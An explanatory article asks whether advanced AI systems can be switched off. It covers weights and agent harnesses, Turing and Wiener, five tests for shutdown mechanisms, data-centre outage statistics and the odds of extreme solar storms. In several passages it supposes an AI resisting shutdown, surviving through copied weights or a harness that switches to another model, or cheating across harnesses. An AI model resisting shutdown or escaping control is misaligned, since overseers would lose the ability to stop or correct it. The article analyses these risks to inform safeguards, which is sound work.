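# Can Advanced AI Be Switched Off? Solar Storms, Infrastructure Failures and Kill Switches as Last Safeguards

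## What does it mean to switch off an advanced AI system?

A shutdown mechanism is anything that stops an artificial intelligence (AI) system from running. Some are accidental, such as a failed cooling pump, a regional blackout, or a solar storm that damages the power grid. Others are deliberate. A company can halt its own model, a government can order the company to do so, chip designers can build limits into the processors, and an army can bomb the building that houses the system. The term "kill switch" usually refers to a deliberate mechanism prepared for use in an emergency.

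People are interested in shutdown because they fear loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Developers train, test and monitor their systems to prevent this, and shutdown is the safeguard that has to work if all those measures fail. In 2026, members of the US Congress from both parties introduced kill-switch bills, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the BBC that society might eventually want rules of this kind, as USA Today reported that September. The newspaper called "kill switch" a catch-all phrase, and its examples range from pulling a plug in one building to shutting down the internet. Because the term covers such different actions, it obscures most of the difficulty of shutting down an AI system, so it helps to look first at what there is to switch off.

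### The parts of an AI system

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers. Developers call the numbers parameters and the file the model's weights. To train the model, they use many processors to adjust the numbers until calculations with them turn a question into a useful answer. After training, the file need not change again, and it does nothing until a computer runs it.

To get anything out of the file, a computer has to load the weights into the memory of AI chips, which are processors specialised for this arithmetic, and run an input through them, a process called inference. A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece takes another round of calculation, so if the chips stop, the text stops mid-sentence. The chips sit in servers in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and network connections. If the power fails, the chips' working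 memory is erased, but a copy of the weights normally remains on disk.

A model that only writes text cannot do much by itself. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, separates the model, which it describes as the engine, from the AI system built around it. It uses "agent" for an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A piece of ordinary software called a harness turns a model into an agent. The harness sends text to the model, reads the reply, carries out any commands it contains (open this file, fetch that web page), feeds the result back and repeats the process. It also keeps the notes and logs that serve as the agent's memory.

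Speaking to USA Today, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared an AI model to an actor and its harness to the stage and script. If one company cuts off access to its model, the harness can send the same request to a rival's. Nguyen put a harness at 20 to 30 lines of code, which can run anywhere on the internet, often across several computers.

As Nguyen argued, an agent needs both a model and a harness. Removing either one stops the agent only until a person or program supplies a replacement. Nguyen's further claim that a model without its harness has no personality, and so cannot be rogue, goes too far. Training leaves tendencies in the weights, and a model that cheats in one harness may well cheat in the next.

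### Five meanings of "off"

With the parts laid out, "switching it off" turns out to describe at least five different acts.

| What people do | What stops | What is left | How it can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt one task | A single run of a single agent | The model and every other run | Someone starts the task again |
| Withdraw a service | Customers' access to one company's model | The machines, the company's own use, rival models | The company restores access, or the harness turns to another model |
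| Cut the power | All computing in the building | Weights and notes on disk, copies elsewhere | Power returns and the servers reload the weights |
| Destroy the hardware | All computing in the building, until someone replaces the chips | Copies of the weights elsewhere | Someone loads a copy onto other chips |
| Delete every copy of the weights | That model, for good | The harness, its notes, other models | Developers train a new model, or the harness turns to another one |

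Cutting the power to an AI system does not delete its weights, which can be stored in a file small enough for one person to carry. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters fill one terabyte at one byte per parameter, or two terabytes at two bytes, and a one-terabyte portable drive fits in a pocket. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) puts the one-byte version of one such model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at about a terabyte. The newer *Kimi K3*, whose full weights Moonshot AI has released for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which one person can still carry.

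The file can also be moved quickly. A connection of one gigabit per second carries a terabyte in about 2.2 hours, and a connection ten times faster carries it in about 13 minutes. Transfers inside a data centre are faster still. Moonshot AI distributes a program, *Checkpoint Engine*, that replaces the weights of Kimi K2 on thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. Moonshot AI wrote it for training, which requires sending new weights to the running copies repeatedly.

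A power cut keeps a model off for longer than the outage itself, because the model has to be restarted. In LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), another trillion-parameter model, Ling-2.6-1T, took 8.8 minutes to start, including about 495 seconds to load the weights. A one-hour outage would therefore keep that model off for roughly an hour and nine minutes, plus the time the servers need to boot. LMSYS then cut the start-up to about half a minute by keeping a prepared copy of the weights in the chips' memory. A blackout would erase that copy, so the nine-minute figure is the better guide after a real loss of power.

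This work is meant to keep interruptions short for companies that sell AI around the clock. LMSYS also describes standby copies that take over in under a second when the main one fails. Software like this will try to recover from an emergency stop as it would from a crash, unless someone designs it to distinguish the two.

A restart does not need the original building either. A terabyte of weights fills five chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and the working data takes up a few more, so one or two servers can run the model. That is too few to serve millions of customers, so destroying a data centre, unlike deleting files, limits how many copies can run at once, and how fast, until someone finds or buys more chips. But it does not eliminate the model if a copy of the weights exists somewhere else, perhaps in another country.

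Deleting the weights is the only act in the table that permanently ends a particular model, but it is also the hardest to verify, because nobody can search every disk. It is impossible for a model whose weights have been openly released. Even if every copy is deleted, the harness and its notes remain, and a different model could use them to continue the same task.

### Suspension and deletion

Two acts that look the same from outside, a screen going dark, can thus differ completely in whether anyone can undo them. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, build a legal argument on that difference. Their off-switch is a reversible suspension which stores the system's weights and its state, meaning the record of what it was in the middle of doing. Their kill-switch is permanent deletion. (This is narrower than the common usage, in which a kill switch is any emergency control,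 including one that merely pauses the system.)

Alexander and Simon ask what US law should do if a future AI system counted as a person with a right to continue existing. They don't claim that today's systems qualify, and they don't recommend building ones that would. They argue that suspension would resemble quarantine or pre-trial detention, which the law already allows for public safety, while deletion would be closer to execution. They add that digital machines work in clock cycles and so pause constantly, which makes switching one off just a longer pause. They conclude that in almost every scenario that matters for safety, the law would permit suspension and suspension would potentially be enough.

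The distinction is useful even apart from the question of rights. A false alarm does little harm when the operator can restart the system an hour later, so people can use a reversible switch early and on thin evidence. Investigators also need the weights and the logs to find out what went wrong. But someone can steal stored weights, or restart the system too soon under commercial pressure. Whether a reversible shutdown is "potentially adequate for safety" therefore depends on how well people safeguard the stored copy as well as on the switch.

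### The plug, from Turing to Wiener

The idea that people could simply unplug a dangerous machine is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) considered what would follow if machines came to think better than people. He said that even if we could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing was supposing such control only for the sake of argument, though the sentence is often taken as an early proposal for an off switch.

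It is debatable how seriously Turing meant the danger. An article from Oxford University Press (2018) treats the remark as satire on gloomy predictions, and the tone partly supports this, since Turing went straight on to the prospect of pigs or rats superseding us. But he then said that the danger from machines was much closer. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought it could reasonably make people anxious. The remark therefore reads more like a dry joke about a real worry than mockery of it.

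In 1951, pulling the plug was a good way to stop a computer. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs the series that included Turing's talk. In the last broadcast, Maurice Wilkes, who had designed Cambridge's computer, said that the electronic digital machines then in operation could be counted on the fingers of one hand. In its early days, the Cambridge machine typically ran for only minutes between failures. Turing's own machine, at Manchester, held data as patterns of charge on cathode-ray tubes, which faded unless the machine kept rewriting them. The computer was in a single room, and cutting its power erased the data it was working on. However, instructions punched on paper tape could survive a power failure, much as model weights stored on a disk do now.

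Nine years later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that a machine's speed could keep people from switching it off in time, even if they were able to cut its power. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can outpace its operators without being more intelligent than they are. They may understand what it did only long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. If a machine handles its data faster than we can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

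Wiener drew a comparison with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand, because the brain no longer receives information about the body's position. An operator who has a working switch but does not know what the machine is doing has the same problem. Another of Wiener's examples shows that this can happen even when the machine is not fast. The owner of an automated bottle factory is free to stop production, but goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have. Wiener also cited a small real case, a draughts program that could beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

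### Five tests for a shutdown mechanism

Turing's plug and Wiener's late operator already suggest some of the conditions a backstop must meet. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that switching off is practical and effective in many settings, such as a model on known machines. They note that the argument for it assumes that people identify the danger in time, that the danger sits in components they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a greater hazard. Because weights are easy to copy, the shutdown must also last, and because a system might resist, it must work despite resistance. These five conditions can be used to assess any shutdown mechanism, from a software command to a solar storm.

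1. Does it reach every copy? Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that at the scale of a building a kill switch could be "trivially easy". The trouble starts with the second building. It matters here whether the thing to stop is one agent, one model or a whole chain of software and people acting on the model's outputs, since Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping a component is different from stopping the process it belongs to.

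2. Does it act in time? The clock starts when the harm starts, and the hand on the switch comes late in the sequence: somebody has to detect the problem, understand it and decide. Automatic limits can skip the understanding and act on a warning sign alone, at the price of more false alarms. Whatever the system has already sent, sold or broken stays that way.

3. Does it stay effective long enough? A blackout ends when the grid recovers, whether or not anyone has found the fault in the AI system. The time that a mechanism buys has to cover the work people need to do in it, such as tracing copies, securing the weights or repairing whatever let the system loose.

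4. Does it work when the system opposes it? A circuit breaker that passes every maintenance check has proved itself against wear and bad luck, not against an opponent that can plan. Wiener saw the tension in wanting machines that are both clever and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Whether capable systems would have reasons to resist is a separate matter. A backstop for loss of control has to allow for it, because the emergency it exists for may be the very one in which the system does not cooperate.

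5. Does it harm people less than the danger it averts? Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything else running there too. If hospitals, banks or shippers have come to rely on an AI system, Sienicki and Sienicki note, its operators can keep both the legal authority and the physical means to stop it and still find that they hardly dare to, unless they have a tested fallback. The answer also depends on the danger and not on the mechanism alone. A week without electricity across a continent would be a monstrous response to a fraud committed by one agent, and it might be a price worth paying to prevent the deaths of millions.

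## How often do equipment failures and blackouts stop AI systems?

Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports, from Control Plane's outage tracker, 18 major failures at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and the network company Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, or about one every two and a half weeks. AI companies rent much of their computing from such providers, so some of these failures also stop AI services, though usually in one place and for a few hours. A blackout outside a data centre often does not interrupt its work, because operators design for occasional grid failures.

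### From the power cut to the restart

When grid power fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over. At most critical sites, electricity flows through the UPS all the time, so the servers' supply is not interrupted. The batteries typically last only minutes, and in that time a controller, a small industrial computer, has to detect the loss of voltage, start the diesel generators, synchronize them and switch the building over to them.

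The generators then run for as long as they have fuel. Davis (2024), in *Why didn’t data center operators notice the 2024 solar storms?*, reported that sites usually store enough for 12 hours or more at full load, and that cautious operators store enough for several days. Most sites run well below full load, so their fuel lasts longer, and operators can extend it further by shutting down less important computers. Once the stored fuel runs out, they depend on deliveries. Davis warned that in a wide blackout the demand for diesel could exceed what fuel stations hold and what the available tankers can carry.

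When the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, engineers restored most of the supply within a day. A data centre with enough generator fuel for 12 hours at full load could have run at half load through that blackout without a delivery. Fuel becomes the weak point when a large region loses power for several days, as might happen after an extreme solar storm.

Heat can stop the chips much sooner. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server becomes heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove it also need power. Some racks of AI servers draw more than 100 kilowatts. If such a rack weighed a tonne and had the heat capacity of steel, it would warm by about 12°C a minute without cooling, so servers shut down automatically to prevent damage. This happened in May 2026 in an AWS availability zone in Northern Virginia. (An availability zone is one or more data centres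 that a cloud company keeps separate from its others in the region, with their own power and cooling.) According to Control Plane's tracker, most affected services took 21.5 hours to recover.

Backup equipment can also fail. In March 2025, a Google Cloud zone in Ohio lost grid power and then its UPS batteries failed, causing an outage of just over six hours (TechRadar, *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted*). In the Netherlands in July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop tripped a protective breaker, cooling failed, and three services went down for nearly 15 hours (Google Cloud, 2026).

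Google Cloud's (2026) minute-by-minute account of a failure at its London data centre that October shows the whole sequence. At 06:53 on 20 October, an underground cable failed outside the site. There was a second grid feed, but engineers had disconnected it for repairs. The generators should then have started. Their main and backup controllers both read the same sensors, which measured voltage on the grid side of the disconnected breaker. The second feed was still live up to that breaker, so both controllers detected a healthy supply and neither started the generators. For the same reason, the controllers blocked the command when staff tried to switch the supply remotely. The batteries, which could last about five minutes, had run out by 07:00.

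Staff brought in power from a standby grid connection, and it reached the data halls at 08:20, after the servers had been off for 80 minutes. Google didn't count the outage as over until 13:08, nearly five hours later, because many storage devices had lost power abruptly and engineers wanted to check that the data was intact before letting customers back in. Starting a trillion-parameter model, which took nine minutes when LMSYS measured it, is therefore only the last step of a real restart.

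Some large AI sites now generate their own electricity and run on it continuously. A grid blackout makes little difference to them, and the size of the diesel tank matters little at sites that burn piped gas. These sites depend on their own turbines or engines and on the gas supply, which may itself depend on the grid because some pipeline compressors run on grid electricity. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) treats the reliability of these plants as an open question, especially when a data-centre company runs them instead of an electricity company. It adds that owners may create new risks if they trade power or cut their demand when the grid is under strain.

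### What the statistics measure

The best regular figures come from the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres and advises their operators. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked owners and operators in spring 2026 whether their organisation had suffered an impactful outage in the past three years. Of the 715 who answered, 47% said yes, compared with 74% in 2020. One in ten of those organisations rated its worst outage serious or severe.

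If the risk were the same every year, 47% over three years would mean that about 19% of organisations have an outage in any one year, and about one in 60 has a serious or severe one. But an organisation may run one building or fifty, so these numbers do not give the failure rate of a single building, let alone that of an AI model that runs in many buildings.

Power was the main cause of the most recent impactful outage for 56% of respondents who described one, up from 45% a year earlier. Only 85 people answered that question, so even if they were a perfectly random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The rise may therefore be due to chance, and Donnellan and colleagues suggest that the 2025 figure was unusually low. A separate survey, which they used for the May analysis, asked which equipment caused power-related outages. Respondents could pick up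 to three answers, and 39% chose the UPS, 34% the switches that transfer a site from one supply to another, and 28% the generators, all of which operators install to survive a power cut.

The May analysis bases its duration figures on 122 outages that news media, companies and other public sources reported in 2025. Companies resolved 55% of them within 12 hours. The share that lasted more than 48 hours rose for the second year running, partly because broken fibre and undersea cables need physical repair. The analysts rate the accuracy of public reports as poor, because the count misses outages that no journalist or customer mentions.

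This evidence barely covers large AI sites. Most of them opened recently, and people outside the companies know little about how often they fail. Some firms built training sites quickly, using designs from cryptocurrency mining with little backup, although Donnellan and colleagues see a move towards sturdier designs. They also report near misses in which very large data centres could have caused major grid outages. If they are right that this danger has grown, the construction of AI data centres is making regional blackouts somewhat more likely while also adding sites that can keep running through them.

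### The largest recent failures

Power failures do stop AI models, but the effects can be limited to one region. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that a power event disrupted Azure's West US region for more than 20 hours in February 2026. IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft Foundry* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's alert, lists the Azure OpenAI Service among the services affected, but only in that region.

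The following month, a software fault made GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that Microsoft offers through Azure, unreliable in seven regions at once. Customers received error messages for about 20 hours. Microsoft traced the fault to its own platform. No fire or power cut in the table below affected as many regions.

| Event | Cause | Reach | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean government data centre, September 2025 | Battery fire | Hundreds of government systems | Some data lost for good | Donnellan and colleagues |
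| AWS, October 2025 | Fault in the software that manages internet addresses | Thousands of businesses | Several hours for many users | Donnellan and colleagues |
| Azure West US, February 2026 | Power failure | One region | 20 h 26 min | Microsoft |
| GPT-5.2 on Azure, March 2026 | Platform fault | Seven regions | 20 h 12 min | Microsoft |
| AWS Northern Virginia, May 2026 | Overheating and power loss | One zone | 21 h 30 min for most services | Financial Express |
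| Azure West US 2, May 2026 | Lightning, then cooling failure | Two zones | 22 h 6 min | Financial Express |
| Google Cloud London, October 2026 | Cable fault, then generators that never started | One zone, with overload in two others | 6 h 8 min | Google Cloud |

An outage can also cut people off from an AI system without stopping it. In November 2025, a configuration error at Cloudflare, which carries traffic between users and websites, broke connections to many online services. When such a network fails, a chatbot behind it becomes unreachable, but its chips keep running. This kind of outage would be a poor way to stop a system that people had lost control of, particularly if its agents had another route to the internet.

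An outage could even hinder the people responding to an AI emergency. In November 2026 a server update, a software bug and a shortage of capacity together brought down Microsoft's email, meeting and document services. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected. A company's models can keep running when its email fails, which could leave staff unable to reach each other during an emergency.

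Fires do the most lasting damage. The South Korean fire, which started when a lithium-ion battery overheated during its removal, destroyed hundreds of terabytes of government data. After a fire at a Delhi data centre in June 2026, Google Cloud services in India were interrupted for about a week, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. After drone strikes on AWS sites in the Middle East that spring, InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that customers would not recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or in only one zone in the United Arab Emirates. Accidents can therefore delete model weights permanently, but only if the same fire reaches every copy. AI companies have strong reason to keep copies in separate places, because the weights are very expensive to produce and fit on a portable drive.

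### How training survives interruptions

A model in training is easier to interrupt than one in use. During training, thousands of chips work in step on one calculation, so a single failed chip can hold up all the others. Donnellan and colleagues note that operators repeatedly stop and restart training runs because components fail.

Training can resume after a failure because the software saves checkpoints to disk at intervals. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights, the running averages used to decide how far to adjust each weight next, and a record of how much of the training data has been processed. After a failure, engineers or an automatic program replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. If failures happen at random times, half an interval's work has to be repeated on average.

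Saving checkpoints more often takes up more of the chips' time but leaves less work to repeat after a failure. If *s* is the time needed to save a checkpoint, *M* is the average time between failures and *T* is the interval between checkpoints, saving takes up a fraction *s*/*T* of the chips' time and repeated work takes up about *T*/(2*M*). Their sum is smallest when *T* equals √(2*sM*).

Suppose that each chip fails once in five years on average and that saving a checkpoint takes one minute. With 10,000 chips, something fails about every 4.4 hours. The best interval between checkpoints is about 23 minutes, and checkpoints and repeated work together take up nearly 9% of the computing time. With 100,000 chips, something fails every 26 minutes, the best interval shrinks to about seven minutes, and the share of time lost rises to around 28%. Developers reduce this loss by saving in the background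 and keeping spare machines ready. These numbers are illustrative, but interruptions do become more troublesome as sites grow, which is why companies put so much effort into recovering from them quickly.

A power cut during a training run therefore costs money and sets the run back by minutes or hours of work. The checkpoint on disk is also a working copy of the unfinished model, which someone could load elsewhere.

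### Why two sites rarely fail together, and when they do

A company that must avoid interruptions runs its service at more than one site. Suppose that a site is down 0.02% of the time, or about 1.75 of the 8,760 hours in a year. (The London failure alone equalled three and a half years of such downtime.) If a second site is just as reliable and fails independently of the first, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.0002 × 0.0002, or 4 in 100 million. Over a year of about 31.5 million seconds, they are down together for roughly 1.3 seconds. A third independent site would reduce this to a quarter of a millisecond.

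If this sum described the real world, accidents would practically never stop a system with copies in several places. It depends entirely on the word "independent". A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent systems at once. Reliability engineers often describe it with a number called beta (β), the share of a site's downtime that comes from causes that also take down the other site. If *q* is the fraction of time that each site is down, then

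fraction of time both are down ≈ β*q* + (1 − β)²*q*²

With β at 5%, the two sites are down together for about 5.3 minutes a year instead of 1.3 seconds, or about 250 times longer. Nearly all of that downtime comes from the first term, and adding a third site with the same weakness would not reduce it.

Google's London data centre had 2N power, meaning a complete duplicate of every critical supply path. In the July survey, 44% of operators named 2N as their most common arrangement for power equipment, and 40% named N+1, which means one spare unit beyond the number they need. Google had also duplicated the generators' controllers, but both ran identical logic on shared sensors, so for this fault they were no more reliable than one controller, with a β of 100%.

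Weather can also cut power to several separate zones at once, as lightning did around Azure's West US 2 region in May 2026. According to a copy of Microsoft's notice in Pingoru's *Azure incident*, the generators started, but some could not synchronise under the sudden load, and others overheated and shut down because the cooling had lost power as well. Zones can also fail together because they share a wall or a pipe. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2023) reports that a cooling pipe in Paris leaked into a room of backup batteries and started a fire, and the power then had to be shut off.

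When one site fails, the extra work can overload its backup sites. When the London zone failed, its work moved automatically to the two neighbouring zones and used up their spare capacity. Services there, including Vertex AI Prediction, which customers use to run AI models, slowed or returned errors. Google's Apigee X kept three copies of its data so that it could keep working if any one zone failed, but a scheduling mistake had put two of the copies in the zone that did. Google found no effect outside the London region.

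The whole industry may share weaknesses of this kind. After the London outage, Scott Dawson of the payments company DECTA asked in ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* how many banks know whether their backup supplier runs on the same Google infrastructure as their main one. An agent that switches to a rival's model when its first choice fails is similarly exposed if both companies rent from the same cloud. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reported that users of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok once all complained of outages at the same time, which led to speculation about shared infrastructure. The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of roughly 11,000 complaints on the website Downdetector and the companies had not given a cause.

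So an accident that stops a widely copied AI system would have to affect something the copies share. That is most likely to be software, since a company can send one faulty update to every region in minutes. But the company can usually withdraw the update too, and it has strong commercial reasons to do so quickly.

Companies also learn from each failure. After London, Google corrected the controllers' logic, began checking sites with similar layouts around the world, and had staff practise the revised emergency procedure, including starting the generators by hand, twice per shift. Much can still be improved, since 89% of operators with an impactful outage told Donnellan and colleagues that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. These improvements make an accidental shutdown less likely for any AI system in a data centre, including a dangerous one. Backup power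 also protects against a deliberate power cut. The Indian Express (2026) lists backup systems among the reasons an AI kill switch would be hard to build. If a government ordered the grid operator to disconnect a dangerous data centre, the batteries would take over at once and the generators would start a few minutes later, unless someone inside the building had disabled them first.

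## How often do extreme solar storms strike the Earth?

Unlike most accidents, a solar storm can affect several regions at once, so it might stop an AI system that has copies in each of them. The largest on record, in September 1859, disrupted telegraphs around the world, and a repeat could disturb power grids on several continents within hours. Researchers' estimates of the chance of such a storm in a given decade range from about one in eight to less than one in a hundred. The estimates differ mostly because researchers extrapolate in different ways from a record of past storms that is too short.

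### Flares, particle storms and coronal mass ejections

People use "solar storm" loosely for three kinds of event that often occur together. A solar flare is an intense burst of radiation that reaches Earth in about eight minutes and mainly disrupts radio. A particle storm is a stream of protons and other charged particles moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The fastest arrive within an hour and endanger satellites and astronauts. A coronal mass ejection is a cloud of magnetised gas that the Sun throws off, and it usually takes one to three days to reach Earth.

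Coronal mass ejections cause the strongest geomagnetic storms, which are large disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field. In *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms*, Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues (2012) classified structures in the solar wind, the stream of charged particles that constantly flows from the Sun. Among the structures that passed the Earth between 1976 and 2000, clouds with an orderly magnetic field were three to ten times as likely to cause a storm as the others.

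Even in a direct hit, the strength of the storm depends on the direction of the magnetic field inside the cloud. The Earth's field points north at the equator. If the cloud's field points south, the two link up, and energy from the cloud flows into the space around the Earth. If it points north, the Earth's field deflects most of the cloud. *Extreme solar events* (2022), a review, cites an estimate that one very fast cloud would have caused a storm roughly one and a half times as strong as that of 1859 if its field had pointed south.

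During a solar storm, the magnetic field at the ground changes quickly. This change drives currents through power lines and other long conductors, which can cause a blackout.

### How strong were the storms on record?

Researchers usually rank storms by the Dst (disturbance storm time) index. Four observatories at low latitudes, in South Africa, Japan, Hawaii and Puerto Rico, record the horizontal strength of the Earth's magnetic field. Analysts subtract the normal daily variation, correct for latitude and average the four results for each hour. In a storm, charged particles trapped around the Earth form a ring of current whose field opposes the Earth's, so the index falls. On a quiet day it stays within about 20 nanotesla (nT) of zero. A storm's strength is the lowest value the index reaches, given here without the minus sign. The storm of March 1989, the strongest since the index began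 in 1957, measured 589 nT.

The index is only a rough guide to a storm's effect on any particular power grid, because it averages over an hour and uses stations far from the auroral zones, while power lines respond to local changes from one minute to the next. For the British grid, *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026) therefore uses the change in the magnetic field per minute. Its reasonable worst case, expected about once a century, is a change of 5,000 nT in one minute, in a spike that lasts one to five minutes and covers a few hundred kilometres.

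The 1859 storm came a century before the Dst index. Two astronomers, Richard Carrington and Richard Hodgson, saw a flare through their telescopes, and the storm began 17.6 hours later. A "Carrington-class" storm is about as strong as this one, but estimates of the 1859 storm's strength rest on readings from a single observatory, Colaba in Bombay, where staff read the instruments by eye. *The extreme magnetic storm of 1–2 September 1859* estimated its strength at about 1,760 nT, which seemed to fit a momentary disturbance of 1,600 nT at Colaba. But Dst is an hourly average, which is always lower than the peak within that hour.

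Love and colleagues (2024), in *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm*, averaged the Colaba readings over the worst hour and used 18 modern storms to estimate how far one station's figure tends to differ from the worldwide index. They estimated the storm's intensity at 964 nT, with a 68% chance that the true value lay between 855 and 1,087 nT.

The reading of 1,821 nT at 06:20 Universal Time remains problematic. Seven minutes later the disturbance was 1,386 nT, the highest value apart from that one. A measurement expected shortly before the extreme reading is missing from the observatory's yearbook. According to the statistical model, only about one in a million storms of this strength would produce such a value at such a station. Other electric currents high above Bombay may have added to the disturbance, or the staff may have struggled to take measurements while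 the field was swinging so wildly. Without the 06:20 reading, the estimate falls to 866 nT (768 to 977).

| Storm | Strength on the Dst scale |
|---|---|
| September 1859 | 866 or 964 nT; earlier estimates from 850 to 1,760 nT |
| February 1872 | At least 834 nT |
| May 1921 | Comparable to 1859 and 1872 |
| March 1989 | 589 nT |
| October 2003 | 383 nT |
| July 2012 | Missed the Earth; models give 495 to 1,182 nT for a direct hit |
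| May 2024 | The strongest since October–November 2003, and weaker than March 1989 |

The figure for 1872 comes from *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025), which ranks that storm among the three largest ever observed, along with those of 1859 and 1921. The 1859 storm, known as the Carrington event, was therefore not a unique occurrence. *The Gannon Storm* (2026) describes the most recent large storm, in May 2024, which many people remember for auroras far from the poles. It was probably less than half as strong as the 1859 storm.

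### Tree rings record a different kind of event

Some far more violent solar events have left traces in wood and ice. When high-energy protons strike the atmosphere, they turn some of its nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Trees absorb this carbon, and each ring preserves that year's level. Rings from 774–775 show a sharp jump, and researchers have since found a few others like it. The events behind these jumps are called Miyake events, after the physicist Fusa Miyake. Hapgood and colleagues treat them as very severe radiation storms that occur on a timescale of thousands of years and would seriously endanger aircraft and spacecraft.

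These are evidence of particles, not of magnetic disturbance, and one often occurs without the other, so they do not show that there were geomagnetic storms ten times as strong as Carrington. *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints on the Carrington* (2026) looks at the 50 largest geomagnetic storms since 1957, which reduce to 31 when storms on consecutive days are counted as one. Only ten of the 31 came within five days of a particle storm energetic enough for detectors on the ground to register, and even those ten may not all have shared a source on the Sun with the particle storm. The strongest geomagnetic storm ever measured may have come with no particle storm, or with one too weak to leave detectable chlorine-36 in the ice.

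Tree rings therefore cannot provide a Dst value. The Sun may also have ejected a large magnetic cloud towards the Earth in 774, but the carbon does not show whether it hit or which way its field pointed. Estimates of how often Carrington-class storms occur must be based on the magnetic record instead.

### Estimating a rate from a short record

The Dst index covers less than 70 years and includes no Carrington-class storm, so researchers can't estimate how often such storms occur by counting them. Instead, they fit a curve to the recorded storms, from common to rare, and extrapolate to more extreme ones. The estimated rate depends heavily on which curve they choose.

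Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019), in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, estimate that storms above 200 nT occur 1.78 times a year and storms above 400 nT occur 1.63 times a decade. Doubling the strength thus makes a storm about 11 times rarer. If every further doubling does the same, the rates follow a power law, and a storm above 800 nT occurs about once in 67 years. If instead every further 200 nT makes a storm 11 times rarer, the rates follow an exponential curve. Going from 400 to 800 nT then takes two such steps, so the same storm occurs about once in 730 years. Both curves fit the two estimated rates, and telling them apart requires data on stronger storms, of which there are hardly any.

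The best-known estimate comes from Pete Riley of Predictive Science, who in 2012 used a power law to put the chance of a storm above 850 nT in the following decade at about 12%. The funder Coefficient Giving considers this the most influential study outside academia, and cites a Wired headline that turned the figure into a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe by 2020. It also objects that a power law has a fat tail, meaning that even very extreme events remain relatively common. In a later talk, *On the Probability of Occurrence of Extreme Space Weather Events*, Riley (2014) stated his assumptions that storms occur at a roughly steady rate, are independent of one another and follow a power law.

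Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, estimated the chance of an extreme storm in a given decade by fitting two curves to the data. The power law gave 10.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 18.7%. A lognormal curve, whose tail thins out faster, gave 3.0% (0.6% to 9.0%). The lognormal interval lies almost entirely within the power-law interval, so the data hardly favour either curve.

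Moriña and colleagues estimated a 0.92% chance, with an interval from 0.46% to 1.88%, of a storm above 850 nT in the next ten years, given that none had come since 1859. They found that the strengths of storms fit an exponential tail and not a power law. They also rejected the assumption that storms occur independently at a steady rate, because the gaps between them were too uneven, with many short and some very long. They instead used a Weibull distribution, which allows the chance of another storm to fall as a quiet spell goes on.

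That last premise is doubtful, since the storms of 1872 and 1921 were about as strong. Counting from 1921 instead raises the estimate only to about 1.0%. For the 167 years since 1859, the model predicts about 0.35 further storms above 800 nT and only about a 6% chance of two or more, yet there seem to have been two. The old magnetic values are uncertain and 6% is not negligible, but this suggests that the estimate is on the low side.

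Studies that use longer records tend to give estimates in between. EarthSky reported that Sandra Chapman of the University of Warwick and her colleagues used data from 14 solar cycles, where others had used the last five, and found a 0.7% chance of a Carrington-class storm per year, or about 7% per decade. *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure* cites an analysis by Kataoka that gives 4–6% per decade. *Extreme solar events* lists published waiting times for a storm of 850 nT, which range from 49 to 333 years, with a median of 93.

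A longer record does not remove the uncertainty, however. Love (2021), in *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities*, fitted three different curves to the intensities of the two strongest storms of each solar cycle since 1902. All three described the data well, and standard tests could not determine which was best. The curve with the thinnest tail put the once-a-century storm at 663 nT, well below the intensity of the 1859 storm.

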